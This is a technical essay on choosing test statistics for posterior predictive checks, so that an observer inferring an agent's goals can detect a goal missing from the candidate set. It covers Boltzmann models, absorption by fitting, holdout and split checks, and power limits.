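# Choosing test statistics that can reveal a goal missing from the candidate set

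## What a goal model predicts and how a predictive check tests it

Goal inference means working out what an agent, such as a person, animal, robot or computer program, is trying to achieve from what it does. An observer records the agent's behavior, lists some goals that might explain it, and calculates how probable each goal is given that behavior. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning and usually try to recover a reward function, which assigns each state of the world a number for how good it is for the agent. Researchers in automated planning call it goal recognition and tend to work with target states, such as holding a gem or standing on a particular square.

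The calculation covers only the goals on the list. If the agent's real goal is missing, or the agent has a second goal alongside a listed one, the calculation returns a wrong or incomplete answer without any sign of a problem. A posterior predictive check is a statistical method for detecting this. The observer simulates behavior from the fitted model, computes a number such as the average length of a run for both the simulated and the real behavior, and compares the two. Which number the observer picks matters a lot, because many natural choices come out the same whatever the agent's real goal is.

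### From a goal to probabilities

A goal, such as reaching a door, predicts an agent's behavior only when the observer combines it with a model of how the agent acts on its goals. A goal hypothesis is a reward function or target state that, together with such a model, gives probabilities for the agent's behavior. The candidate set is the set of goal hypotheses that the observer has listed and fitted. An unlisted goal is one that influences the agent but is not in the candidate set.

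The usual model of action is the Boltzmann model, in which the agent takes better options more often but does not always take the best one. Write Q_g(s, a) for the value, by the lights of goal g, of taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. Then

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a)),

where ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best option almost every time. With two options, the odds of the better one are exp(β × the difference in value), so a difference of 1 gives the better option 73% of the choices at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. If the difference is zero the choices split evenly, and no value of β changes that.

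Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built goal inference on this formula. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each reward function before seeing any behavior. The likelihood is the probability that a given reward function assigns to the recorded actions. If the agent follows a fixed policy, the probabilities of its separate actions simply multiply. Bayes' theorem then combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each candidate after seeing the record y:

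P(g, β | y) ∝ P(g, β) × ∏ P(a_t | s_t, g, β).

Ramachandran and Amir treated β as a fixed parameter, but an observer who does not know how reliable the agent is can infer β along with the goal, as in the formula here. They wanted a distribution over reward functions because behavior rarely identifies just one. In their small example, an agent keeps returning to a cluster of three states, and a large reward at any one of the three would explain this behavior.

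A second version of the model gives probabilities to whole runs. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a run τ by a list of feature counts φ(τ). In their application, the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the features were things like miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. With a weight θ for each feature, the model is

p(τ | θ) ∝ exp(θ · φ(τ)).

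This form applies when each action has only one possible outcome. Runs with equal total reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a run's probability by the same factor.

The action form and the trajectory form can differ in the probabilities they assign to equally good runs. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally rewarding paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The trajectory form gives each path probability 1/3. In the action form, the agent first chooses between two directions, so the separate path gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. Predicting an even split between equally good options therefore depends on both the goal and the action model, and an observer testing that prediction has to specify the action model.

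Newer methods often replace the Boltzmann formula but keep a fixed list of candidate goals. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans only a few steps ahead and then replans. This lets an observer recognize the goal behind a failed attempt, such as when the agent uses its only key on the wrong door. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, 2026) learns one policy per candidate goal from demonstrations and scores new behavior against each policy. Both methods describe imperfect agents better than the Boltzmann model does, but they still choose only among the listed goals.

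### Why some candidate always comes out ahead

Posterior probabilities add up to one over the candidate set, however poorly the candidates fit the record. For two candidates with equal priors, the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their likelihoods, so the absolute size of the likelihoods has no effect. If one candidate gives the record a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other 10⁻¹⁴, the first gets 99% of the posterior, exactly as it would if the figures were 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. According to *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (Kruschke, 2013), the posterior identifies only which values are "relatively less bad than the others". More data does not fix this, and usually makes the observer more certain of the least bad candidate.

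The raw likelihood alone can't test a goal model either, because any specific long record is improbable, even under the true goal. For example, a particular sequence of 40 fair coin flips has a probability of about one in a trillion. A low likelihood is informative only when compared with the likelihoods the model would typically produce if it were right, which we can find by simulating records from the model.

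### The check, step by step

Rubin (1984) formally defined the posterior predictive check in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) extended it and worked out how to compute it in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*. The check applies to a goal model as follows.

1. Draw a goal g and a rationality parameter β from the posterior.
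2. Simulate an agent with that g and β for as many runs as the real record contains, from the same starting positions.
3. Compute the chosen statistic T on the simulated runs.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times, which gives a distribution of T.
5. Compute T on the real runs and see where it falls in that distribution.

Drawing new values of g and β from the posterior for each simulation carries the observer's uncertainty about them into the results. Computing the posterior usually takes the most computation, but the observer needs it anyway, and the same simulated runs can be used for any number of statistics. The multinomial logit, economists' standard model of choices between products, is closely related to the Boltzmann model, and Brathwaite (2018), in *Check yourself before you wreck yourself*, applied nearly the same procedure to a model of which car a household would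 buy.

The p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one:

p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y),

where y_rep stands for a simulated, or replicated, record. A two-sided p-value also counts simulated values equally far out on the other side. Gelman and colleagues would rather see the whole distribution plotted with the observed value marked on it, since a plot also shows how large the mismatch is. For a yes-or-no test the observer fixes a threshold, say 0.05, and raises an alarm when p falls below it. A false alarm is an alarm when the candidate set does contain the agent's goal and the action model is right. Power is the probability of an alarm when a given unlisted goal is at work. Power always refers to some particular unlisted goal, so one statistic can have high power against a taste for keys and none against a fear of the dark.

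A threshold of 0.05 does not guarantee a false alarm rate of 5%, because the observer uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Fitting brings the simulations closer to the record, so p-values cluster around 1/2 even when the model is true. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) describes this pattern and its one exception, pivotal statistics, whose distribution under the model is the same for every value of the parameters. With other statistics, false alarms tend to be rarer than the threshold implies, but *Asymptotically well-calibrated Bayesian p-value using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* (2025) points out that the test also has less power to detect a wrong model. One remedy is to fit the model on some runs and check it on others. According to *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026), this holdout version has the stated false alarm rate under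 standard conditions, though it leaves fewer runs for fitting.

A predictive check can compare a quantity that depends on the goal as well as the behavior. Average path length depends only on the behavior, but the total value that the agent gave up by not choosing the best action at each step also depends on the goal, because a step away from one target may be a step toward another. Gelman and colleagues write T(y) for a statistic of the data and D(y; θ) for a discrepancy that also depends on the parameters, here g and β. The term "discrepancy statistic" covers both. A discrepancy has no single observed value because it varies with the parameters, so the observer computes D twice for each draw from the posterior, once on the real runs and once on the simulated ones. The p-value is the share of draws in which D is at least as large on the simulated runs as on the real ones.

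The choice between a statistic of the data and a discrepancy can change the result of a check. Gelman and colleagues work through a linear model with 200 parameters and 250 data points, where the misfit after the best possible fit is 80 and its expected value is 50. As a statistic of the data, that misfit is three standard deviations above its expected value. The corresponding discrepancy, computed over the whole posterior, is only one standard deviation above, which would not be surprising.

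### An agent with a useless key

In a simple example, an agent starts on one side of a block of wall in the middle of a room and can go around it to the left or right. The room's left and right halves are mirror images, except that a key lies on the left-hand route. There is no door for the key to open. The observer's candidate goals are three squares beyond the wall, one behind another on the center line. In 40 runs, the agent nearly always takes a short path to the farthest square and stops there, so the posterior concentrates on "reach the farthest square", with a high β.

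In 30 of the 40 runs the agent goes left, past the key.

Success rate and path length look normal because the two routes are equally long and lead to the same place, so a record with 20 runs on each side would give the same figures. The number of runs that pass the key is unusually high. Every candidate target is equally far by either route, so every candidate predicts an even split at every β, and the simulated counts follow the distribution of heads in 40 fair coin flips, with mean 20 and standard deviation about 3.2. The probability of a count of 30 or more is 0.0011, which is the one-sided p-value. The two-sided p-value is 0.0022. Because the count is pivotal, these figures are exact, and the bunching around 1/2 does not affect them.

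The posterior could not have reflected this, because each candidate gives the 40 left-right choices the same probability, (1/2)⁴⁰, and a factor common to all candidates cancels in Bayes' theorem. The posterior would have been the same if the agent had passed the key 20 times or 40. Yet the observed sequence is about 187 times more probable if the agent tends to go left three times in four than if it favors neither side. In the Boltzmann model with β = 2 and value measured in steps saved, the key needs to be worth only about 0.55 of a step to produce that preference.

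Suppose the observer raises an alarm if the agent goes left in at least 26 of 40 runs, which happens by chance 4.0% of the time. If the agent goes left 75% of the time, the probability of an alarm (the test's power) is 95%. If it goes left 60% of the time, the power drops to 32%, so the absence of an alarm would be little evidence against a faint attraction.

An alarm shows that something is wrong in the combination of candidate goals and action model, but it does not prove that the agent likes keys. A planning program that breaks ties by trying left first would pass the key in all 40 runs even if it had no interest in the key. If the left side offered two equally short paths and the right side one, the trajectory form would predict that two thirds of the runs go left, and 30 out of 40 would have an unremarkable p-value of 0.17. Errors in the action model can also undermine the inference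 of the agent's goal. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model can still recover a reward function that ranks policies correctly if they are wrong about β, but that this does not hold for any other error about how the agent acts. Still, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports behavior like that in the example from a real agent, a language model that picked up a useless key in 67.3% of runs when navigating a grid where the key lay on one of two optimal paths.

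The example is awkward because the key is in plain sight. An observer who thinks of counting passes by the key already half suspects that the agent likes keys, and could simply add that goal to the candidate set and compute its posterior probability. Kruschke recommends roughly this for models in general. He simulated data from a curve, fitted a straight line, and tested for curvature with a reasonable-looking statistic built from the two end points and the two middle ones. The p-value was 0.116, too high to raise concern. When he added a curvature term to the model, its estimate was clearly different from zero. He also warns that an analyst who wants to reject a model can keep inventing statistics until one gives a small p-value.

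Gelman and colleagues hold that a model can fail a check even when no alternative model has been proposed. A search for unlisted goals has to start from this position, because nobody can add a term for a goal that nobody has thought of. But it leaves open which statistic to check. In the room with the key, an observer could also measure how long the agent pauses at the start, which corners it cuts, or whether it stays close to the wall. The user's guide to Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, advises testing something other than the fit of a parameter. This advice is sound and rules out many statistics, but it doesn't single out the left-hand route. How could an observer have chosen to count routes without already suspecting that the key was a goal?

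## Finding behavior the fitted goal model does not already match

The observer can arrive at the route count by studying the model instead of the room. Fitting tunes a goal model to some features of the recorded behavior, so the model will pass a check on those features almost regardless of what the agent wants. An absorbed statistic is one the model matches because of this fitting. The useful statistics measure behavior that the candidate goals leave open, and goals can leave behavior open in three ways.

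### Behavior that goals leave open

Once an observer sets β from the agent's overall error rate, the Boltzmann model also predicts behavior it wasn't tuned to reproduce, including where errors occur, how often two occur in a row, and how much path length varies between runs. If a wrong turn loses the same amount of value at two junctions, the model predicts the same error rate at both. If the real errors are concentrated at one junction, no value of β reproduces the pattern.

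A tie is a situation in which every plausible candidate goal values two or more options equally, like the choice of route around the wall. At a tie, the candidates predict almost nothing about a single run, but they make a sharp prediction about many runs. The Boltzmann model predicts an even split, with a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points over 40 runs but only 1.6 points over 1,000. An agent that goes left 55% of the time would look normal over 40 runs, but over 1,000 it would typically be more than three standard deviations off.

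The model does not cover some behavior, such as how long the agent waits before acting. The Boltzmann formula gives only the probability of each action, so the simulated runs contain no pauses to compare with the real ones. To test timing, the observer has to add a model of it, for instance that pauses follow the same distribution at every junction with the same number of exits. An alarm may then mean only that the added assumption is wrong, perhaps because the agent needs longer to plan at some junctions than at others.

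### Why average features always match

The trajectory form of the model shows absorption most clearly. Written with its normalizing constant, it is

p(τ | θ) = exp(θ · φ(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · φ(τ)),

and the sum runs over all possible runs. For n recorded runs, the log-likelihood is

θ · Σ φ(τ_i) − n log Z(θ).

The maximum-likelihood fit is the θ at which the derivative of this expression is zero. Differentiating the first term gives the total of the observed features. Differentiating log Z(θ) gives the average of φ under the model, because each term of Z picks up a factor φ(τ) and dividing by Z turns the sum into a weighted average. At the fitted value θ̂, therefore,

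(1/n) Σ φ(τ_i) = E[φ(τ) | θ̂].

The predicted average features equal the observed ones whether or not the model is true. Suppose a taxi driver regularly goes out of the way to pass a bakery, and the features are miles driven and hard left turns. The detours add miles, so the fit puts a smaller penalty on miles. The simulated drivers then cover the same average distance as the real one, so the model will always pass a check on average distance. Drawing θ from the posterior changes this only slightly, since the prior affects the fit less as runs accumulate.

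Statisticians call the feature totals sufficient statistics, because the likelihood depends on the record only through them. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007) call a sufficient statistic "virtually useless for model checking" in *Rejoinder*.

A free rationality parameter does the same thing in the action form of the model. For a given goal g, setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

Σ Q_g(s_t, a_t) = Σ E[Q_g(s_t, a) | β̂],

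where both sums run over the situations that the agent actually faced. The fitted β makes the expected total value of the agent's actions equal to the observed total, provided the agent does better than chance by the lights of g. The total value that the agent gave up, which looked like a promising discrepancy, is therefore absorbed too. If the agent gave up that value in pursuit of an unlisted goal, the fit records the loss as noise.

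Suppose an agent makes 100 two-way choices on its way to a target, and the better option always saves one step. In 40 of these choices, the worse option leads past a key. The agent takes the worse option in 13 of those 40 choices and in 7 of the other 60. That is 20 errors in 100 choices, so the odds of the better option are 4 to 1 and the fitted β is ln 4, or about 1.39. The observer concludes that the agent is somewhat unreliable. Agents simulated with this β match the total, with about 20 errors, but make only about 8 of them beside keys, where the real agent made 13.

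### Measuring how much the fit absorbs

Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000) worked out in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models* how a check is affected when the fit partly absorbs its statistic. Let R² be the share of the statistic's variance across records, under the true model, that the feature totals φ explain. When the observer fits β in the action form, the total value of the chosen actions takes the place of φ.

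Measure the statistic in units of its own standard deviation, so that its variance is 1. The features explain R² of this variance and leave a remainder of 1 − R². If a record happens to have high feature totals, the fit moves the prediction up along with them, so only the remainder shows up as a gap between the record and the prediction. The simulated values, meanwhile, have a variance greater than 1. Each simulation draws new parameters from the posterior, which adds a further R². The standardized check value is the gap divided by the spread of the simulations, and under a true model its standard deviation is

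√((1 − R²) / (1 + R²)).

This must be 1 for a 5% test to be valid. The formula is a large-sample approximation for statistics with a roughly normal distribution. For a one-sided check with a nominal 5% threshold, it implies the following.

| R² | Standard deviation of the check value | Deviation needed for an alarm, in true standard errors | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 5% |
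| 0.4 | 0.65 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 4.9 | 0.00004% |
| 1 | 0 | no deviation is enough | 0 |

As R² grows, the posterior predictive check raises fewer false alarms but also detects fewer unlisted goals. At R² = 0.8, if a properly calibrated test on the same statistic would detect an unlisted goal 95% of the time, the posterior predictive check detects it only 5% of the time. Robins and colleagues give an example with R² = 0.98 in which a p-value of 0.25 should worry the analyst. By the formula, the record in that example is 6.7 true standard errors from the model's prediction. They also prove that discrepancies that depend on the parameters have the same problem, even if their expected value under the model is zero for every parameter value.

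For the errors beside keys, R² is 0.4, because 40 of the 100 equally risky choices are there. With a flat prior on the error rate, the posterior predictive p-value for 13 or more errors is 0.085, which is above the 5% threshold. If the model is right, the 20 errors are equally likely to fall on any 20 of the 100 choices, whatever β is, so the probability that 13 or more fall beside keys can be calculated exactly. It is 0.011, so the exact test detects a discrepancy at the 5% level that the posterior predictive check missed.

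An observer can estimate R² before looking at the real value of the statistic. They hold the parameters at their fitted values, simulate a few thousand records, and regress the statistic on the feature totals. For the left-right count in the room with the key, R² is zero because neither the goal nor β affects the choice. This result can make the count stand out even to someone who has no theory about keys. But a low R² is only a first filter, because a statistic that takes the same value for every record is also unrelated to the parameters and detects nothing. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) write in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* that no general check reveals every aspect of a model's predictions.

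Statisticians disagree about whether absorption is a fault. Gelman has argued that the p-value is a valid posterior probability whether or not it is uniformly distributed under a true model. In *Understanding posterior p-values* (2013), he says that a model can fit for one purpose and fail for another. That seems right for an observer who only wants to predict a taxi driver's mileage, since the model only needs to reproduce the average. But the same result is nearly useless to an observer looking for a missing goal. Bayarri and Castellanos write of weak checks in general that passing one "does very little to instill confidence" in the model.

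### Ways around absorption and their costs

The easiest remedy is to choose statistics that have little to do with the fitted parameters. Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017) recommend statistics "orthogonal to the model parameters" in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*. They checked three Gaussian models of air pollution on the skewness of the data, because a Gaussian model has a parameter for the mean but none for skewness. The simplest model failed badly. This approach uses all the data and needs no extra fitting, but it limits the observer to statistics with a low R².

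Observers who want to use a particular statistic can instead remove the part absorbed by the fit. Robins and colleagues subtract the fitted model's prediction from the statistic, then refit the model to each simulated record and do the same subtraction there. If the model is true, the resulting p-values are uniform in large samples. This requires thousands of refits, although a quick approximate update can sometimes replace a full one. Shen (2025), in *Asymptotic well-calibration of the posterior predictive p-value*, proves a similar result for the largest gap between the observed distribution of a quantity, such as path length, and its fitted distribution. In Shen's simulations, the p-values were close to uniform with only 10 observations. A badly chosen prior made them too small in small samples when the fit used posterior means, but maximum-likelihood estimates avoided this.

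The observer can also keep the statistic and recalibrate its p-value. To do this, the observer treats each simulated record as if it were real, computes its p-value, and finds where the actual p-value ranks among the simulated ones. Robins and colleagues show that this recovers the power lost to absorption. The result requires that some variation remain unabsorbed, and *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which none does.

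In their model, the data are Gaussian with an unknown mean and a known variance, and the test statistic is the sample mean. The real data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the sample mean does not converge as the sample grows. Fitting sets the model's mean at the sample mean, so the p-value approaches 0.5 for both Gaussian and Cauchy data. Recalibration spreads the p-values evenly between 0 and 1, again for both kinds of data. This corrects the false alarm rate, but the test still cannot distinguish a wrong model from a right one, which corresponds to R² = 1 in the formula.

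Moran and colleagues recommend the holdout check, which fits the model on one part of the data and tests it on the other. In the Cauchy example, the averages of the two parts differ by far more than the Gaussian model allows, and the probability that the check rejects the model approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. They also fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to 50 observations. The holdout check rejected the overfitted versions, while the ordinary check and two recalibrated ones did not. A goal model with more feature weights than recorded runs may also overfit in a way that these other checks miss.

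Holding out data leaves fewer runs for both fitting and testing, and the result depends on how the runs are split. Splitting the data also rules out any statistic that needs the whole record at once.

A random split has a deeper limitation when the misfit comes from a missing goal. The taxi driver passes the bakery in the held-out trips just as often as in the others. A model fitted to half the trips therefore predicts the average mileage of the other half, and the check passes. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, prove a general version of this. If the fitted model can match the statistic's average, the probability of an alarm does not approach 1 however much data the observer collects. For a two-sided 5% test it approaches

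2Φ(−1.96 / ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ, in their simple examples, is the statistic's real standard deviation divided by the one in the model. If the two agree, the alarm rate is 5%, the same as for a true model. If the real variance is five times too large, the formula gives 38%. If it is five times too small, the test almost never raises an alarm.

Li and Huggins detect such cases by dividing the data into k groups, running a separate holdout check in each, and testing whether the k p-values are uniformly distributed. The power of this divided check approaches 1 whenever the individual p-values are not uniformly distributed, including when they cluster too tightly around 1/2. Li and Huggins simulated count data with about 200 times the variance the model allowed and used the mean as the statistic. As the sample grew, the power of the single-split check stayed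 at about 0.9, the power of the divided check approached 1, and the power of the ordinary posterior predictive check remained near zero.

The divided check needs a lot of data. Li and Huggins suggest making the number of groups, k, slightly smaller than the square root of the number of observations. In their simulations, larger values of k produced too many false alarms. With 400 runs, this gives 18 groups of about 22, each split again into runs for fitting and runs for testing. With 40 runs, it gives six groups of six or seven, which is too few runs per group to fit most goal models. Li and Huggins recommend the single split for small data sets or large misfits.

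Splitting by situation can work better than splitting at random. In *Comment*, Larsen and Lu (2007) analyzed data in five groups, one of which had an average almost three times as high as the others. Ordinary posterior predictive checks gave that group p-values between 0.14 and 0.40 on six discrepancies. When they fitted the model to the other four groups and then checked the omitted group against it, all six p-values were 0.007 or lower. Similarly, if an observer has watched an agent in several rooms and only one contains a key, fitting the model to the other rooms prevents the fit from adjusting to the key's effect. This requires one refit per room and more tests, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

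### Using β itself as the statistic

If β absorbs the effects of a missing goal, a low β might be a sign of one. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed this idea for robots that learn what a person wants from the person's movements. They borrowed it from research on predicting where pedestrians will walk. They call β the robot's "situational confidence", and the robot infers it jointly with the weights θ on the features the person might care about. Doubling θ and halving β gives the same probabilities, so they fix the length of θ at 1 to make β comparable across hypotheses.

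Their rule is to raise an alarm if the most probable β is below a threshold ε under every θ:

for all θ, argmax_β P(β | θ, data) < ε.

A low β under every hypothesis suggests that the right one is missing, whereas a low β under a single hypothesis means only that it explains the behavior poorly, as a wrong candidate normally does. Bobu and colleagues advise using a few simulated trajectories to help set ε, but this does not guarantee any particular false alarm rate.

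In a test of the idea, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct hypothesis. When they had to keep it away from their own bodies, the posterior was spread over all the hypotheses at the lowest values of β, because distance from the body was not among the robot's features.

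The robot had trouble with two variations of the task. In one, which used a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. From these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. In the other, participants had to keep the cup close to the table. This feature was on the robot's list, but the path that scores best on it drops to the table at once, whereas people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot could clearly identify the correct hypothesis only by combining all 12.

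Bobu and colleagues then ran a user study in which 12 new participants pushed the robot's arm to correct it while it moved. The two-by-two design varied whether the robot kept β fixed or estimated it from each push, and whether the robot knew about the feature being corrected. Each participant used both versions of the robot without knowing how they worked. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle.

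The main measure was regret, here the difference in feature values between the robot's path and the intended one. When the robot did not know the feature, estimating β significantly lowered regret (p = 0.001), and the estimated weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When it did know the feature, estimating β had no significant effect on regret (p = 0.9991) or on how much the weights shifted (p = 0.16). In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but no difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted.

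These results support using β to decide how much to learn from a person's input. They are weaker evidence that β can detect unlisted goals, because the user study measured the quality of learning, not how often the alarm rule was right. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing goal from an error in the Boltzmann model. For example, the agent that made 20 errors in 100 choices would have a β of 1.39 whether it made them because it liked keys or because it was clumsy.

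Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest limitation is that a more expressive set of hypotheses is more likely to include a wrong one that explains the behavior reasonably well, which leads the robot to mistake a missing goal for slight noise. The path that avoided the laptop by accident is an example with only three features. With more features, there are more such coincidences and the fit has more parameters to absorb them. They suggest collecting more varied demonstrations, so that no single wrong hypothesis can explain them all.

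The rule misses ties even with a small candidate set. In the room with the useless key, passing the key put the agent at no disadvantage, so β was high and the rule would not have flagged a problem.

A later version of the model, in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), replaces the single β with one for each feature. Each β_i represents how much care the person takes over feature i, and a low value means the demonstrations carry little information about that feature's role. A robot can use these values to choose which of its known features to ask about. An unlisted feature has no β_i, so its influence can only appear as a distorted weight or a low β_i on the listed features, and at a tie it does not appear in either.

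## Which statistics have power against goals nobody has listed

A low R² shows that fitting has little effect on a statistic, but the statistic also has to change when an unlisted goal is present. How much it changes depends on the goal, which the observer doesn't know. The observer can still calculate the change for any hypothetical goal, and the resulting formula shows which goals a given statistic can detect.

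### The gap that remains after refitting

Suppose an agent mostly behaves as the fitted model predicts but also cares a little about an unlisted reward g. In the trajectory form, the real probability of a run is

q(τ) ∝ p(τ | θ) exp(ε g(τ)),

where g(τ) is the amount of unlisted reward in the run and ε is how much the agent cares about it. When ε is small, this tilt multiplies the probability of each run by about 1 + ε(g(τ) − E[g]), so the average of a statistic T shifts by

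ε Cov(T, g).

The observer sees only part of this shift, because the fit adjusts to the changed behavior. Take a model with a single feature φ. The tilt shifts the average of φ by ε Cov(φ, g), and the fit has to match that average. A small change δ in θ moves the model's average of φ by δ Var(φ), so the fit changes θ by

δ = ε Cov(φ, g) / Var(φ).

The new θ also moves the model's prediction for T, by δ Cov(T, φ). Subtracting this from the original shift leaves

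gap = ε [Cov(T, g) − Cov(T, φ) Cov(φ, g) / Var(φ)].

The expression in brackets is the partial covariance of T and g. To compute it, regress T and g on φ across simulated runs, keep the residuals T̃ and g̃, and take their covariance. The same recipe works for any number of features, and the result is

gap = ε Cov(T̃, g̃).

Over n runs the standard error of this gap is SD(T̃)/√n. Dividing by it gives the deviation that a calibrated test sees:

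deviation = √n × ε SD(g) × √(1 − R_g²) × ρ.

The first factor is the sample size, and quadrupling the number of runs doubles the deviation. The strength of the goal, ε SD(g), depends on how much the unlisted reward varies between runs as well as on how much the agent wants it, so a strong desire for something that every run provides equally has no effect. R_g² is the share of the variance of g that the candidates' features explain. If a taxi driver likes bakeries and nearly all the bakeries are beside interstates, "miles of interstate" explains most of g, and the fitted candidates account for most of the effect. The last factor, ρ, is the correlation between T̃ and g̃. It measures how closely the statistic tracks the part of the goal that the candidates' features cannot explain, and it is the only factor that depends on the choice of statistic.

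For the agent that made 20 errors in 100 choices, refitting hid part of the excess of errors beside keys. The agent made 7 errors in the 60 choices away from keys, which suggests that clumsiness alone would have caused about 4.7 errors in the 40 choices beside keys. It made 13 there, an excess of about 8.3. The fitted model, with its lowered β, predicted 8, so the visible gap was only 5, or 60% of the excess, as the formula implies when R_g² is 0.4.

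In the room with the useless key, the fit removes nothing and the route count correlates perfectly with the goal, so R_g² is 0 and ρ is 1. An agent that goes left 75% of the time has ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and SD(g) = 0.5. Over 40 runs, the formula gives a deviation of 3.5 standard errors, slightly above the true value of 3.2 because this tilt is not small. For an agent that goes left 55% of the time over 1,000 runs, the formula and the exact calculation both give 3.2 standard errors.

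This is the standard reasoning behind score tests, applied to goal models. The score is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a parameter, and for the weight on g it is g minus its average. Bickel, Ritov and Stoker (2006), in *Tailor-made tests for goodness of fit to semiparametric hypotheses*, explain that part of this score usually lies in directions that the fitted model can already produce. Subtracting that part leaves the efficient score, which here is g̃. If the observer knew g, the best statistic for detecting a small weight on it would be g itself, because ρ would then equal 1. The observer would not have to fit a model that includes g, because a score test requires only the fit without it.

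An observer can also use T̃ instead of T as the statistic. The R² of T̃ is zero, so its posterior predictive p-values need no correction in large samples.

### Every statistic misses some goals

For any single statistic T, some goals have ρ = 0 if the candidates' features leave at least two independent kinds of reward unexplained. Suppose the left-hand route passes both the key and a loud machine. An agent that likes the key and dislikes the machine just as much will go left in about half its runs. The route count then looks normal, although the agent has two unlisted goals.

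Adding statistics shrinks this blind spot but does not remove it. *Robust Minimum Distance Inference in Structural Models* (2023) uses the rank-nullity theorem of linear algebra to derive the size of the blind spot for a class of tests in economics. By the same argument, if unlisted goals can vary in d independent directions and the observer checks k statistics, there are at least d − k independent directions in which a small tilt changes none of the statistics. For example, with ten directions and three statistics, there are at least seven such directions.

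Omnibus tests detect any fixed departure from a model once there is enough data, but an observer with a limited number of runs needs to detect departures of only a few standard errors. *Möbius-Invariant Goodness-of-Fit Tests for the Spherical Cauchy Model* (2026) develops omnibus tests for a distribution of points on a sphere. If a departure shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so that it stays the same size in standard errors as data accumulate, there is a family of directions in which these tests reject the model no more often than they would if it were true. A small departure in one of these directions looks like a change in the Cauchy model's own parameters, so R_g² is 1 and the fit absorbs it.

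### No statistic is best against everything

If an observer has no idea what the agent might want and treats all unlisted directions as equally likely, every statistic does equally well on average. We can treat g̃ and T̃ as vectors in a d-dimensional space, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. The squared cosines between T̃ and any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so their average is 1/d whichever way T̃ points. If the signal is the squared deviation, every statistic in the space therefore captures on average 1/d of the signal that a perfectly chosen one would capture. For example, with ten directions and a goal that could produce a deviation of 3 standard errors, the available signal is 9, and any one statistic captures 0.9 on average.

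Combining several statistics into one test does not get around this, as Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved. Take any test at all with false alarm rate α, and any set of perpendicular directions. In each direction, find the largest difference between the test's power and α for departures of up to K standard errors. The squares of these differences add up to at most

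α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1).

For α = 5% and K = 1, the limit is 0.082, so a test can reach 25% power, 20 points above its false alarm rate, in at most two of the directions, even if there are thousands. The limit is the same for every sample size because K is measured in standard errors. Every test's power is therefore close to α in all but a finite number of directions. Janssen concludes that the statistician has to decide how to distribute power among the possible departures. His proof covers a model with no free parameters, but in large samples the same argument applies to the directions left over after fitting.

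The limit rises so steeply with K that it is not very informative for a deviation of 3 standard errors, so we calculate the power of two common tests instead. A chi-square test adds up the squared deviations in all d directions, which spreads its power evenly across them. A Bonferroni correction tests each direction separately and divides the 5% false alarm rate among the tests. If a goal produces a deviation of 3 standard errors in one of the directions, the two tests have the following power.

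| Number of directions | Chi-square test | Separate tests with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 3 | 71% | 74% |
| 10 | 49% | 60% |
| 100 | 16% | 35% |

*Inefficient Best Invariant Tests* (Lockhart, 2016) shows why the loss is unavoidable for tests that treat all directions alike. For such a test, power minus the false alarm rate equals the covariance between the test's result and the likelihood ratio averaged over all directions. Each likelihood ratio compares how well one departure explains the data with how well the fitted model does. As the number of directions grows, the average ratio approaches 1 for practically every data set, so the covariance approaches zero and power falls toward the false alarm rate. The same identity holds for any other test's power averaged over equally likely directions, so a test that favors some directions cannot do better on average.

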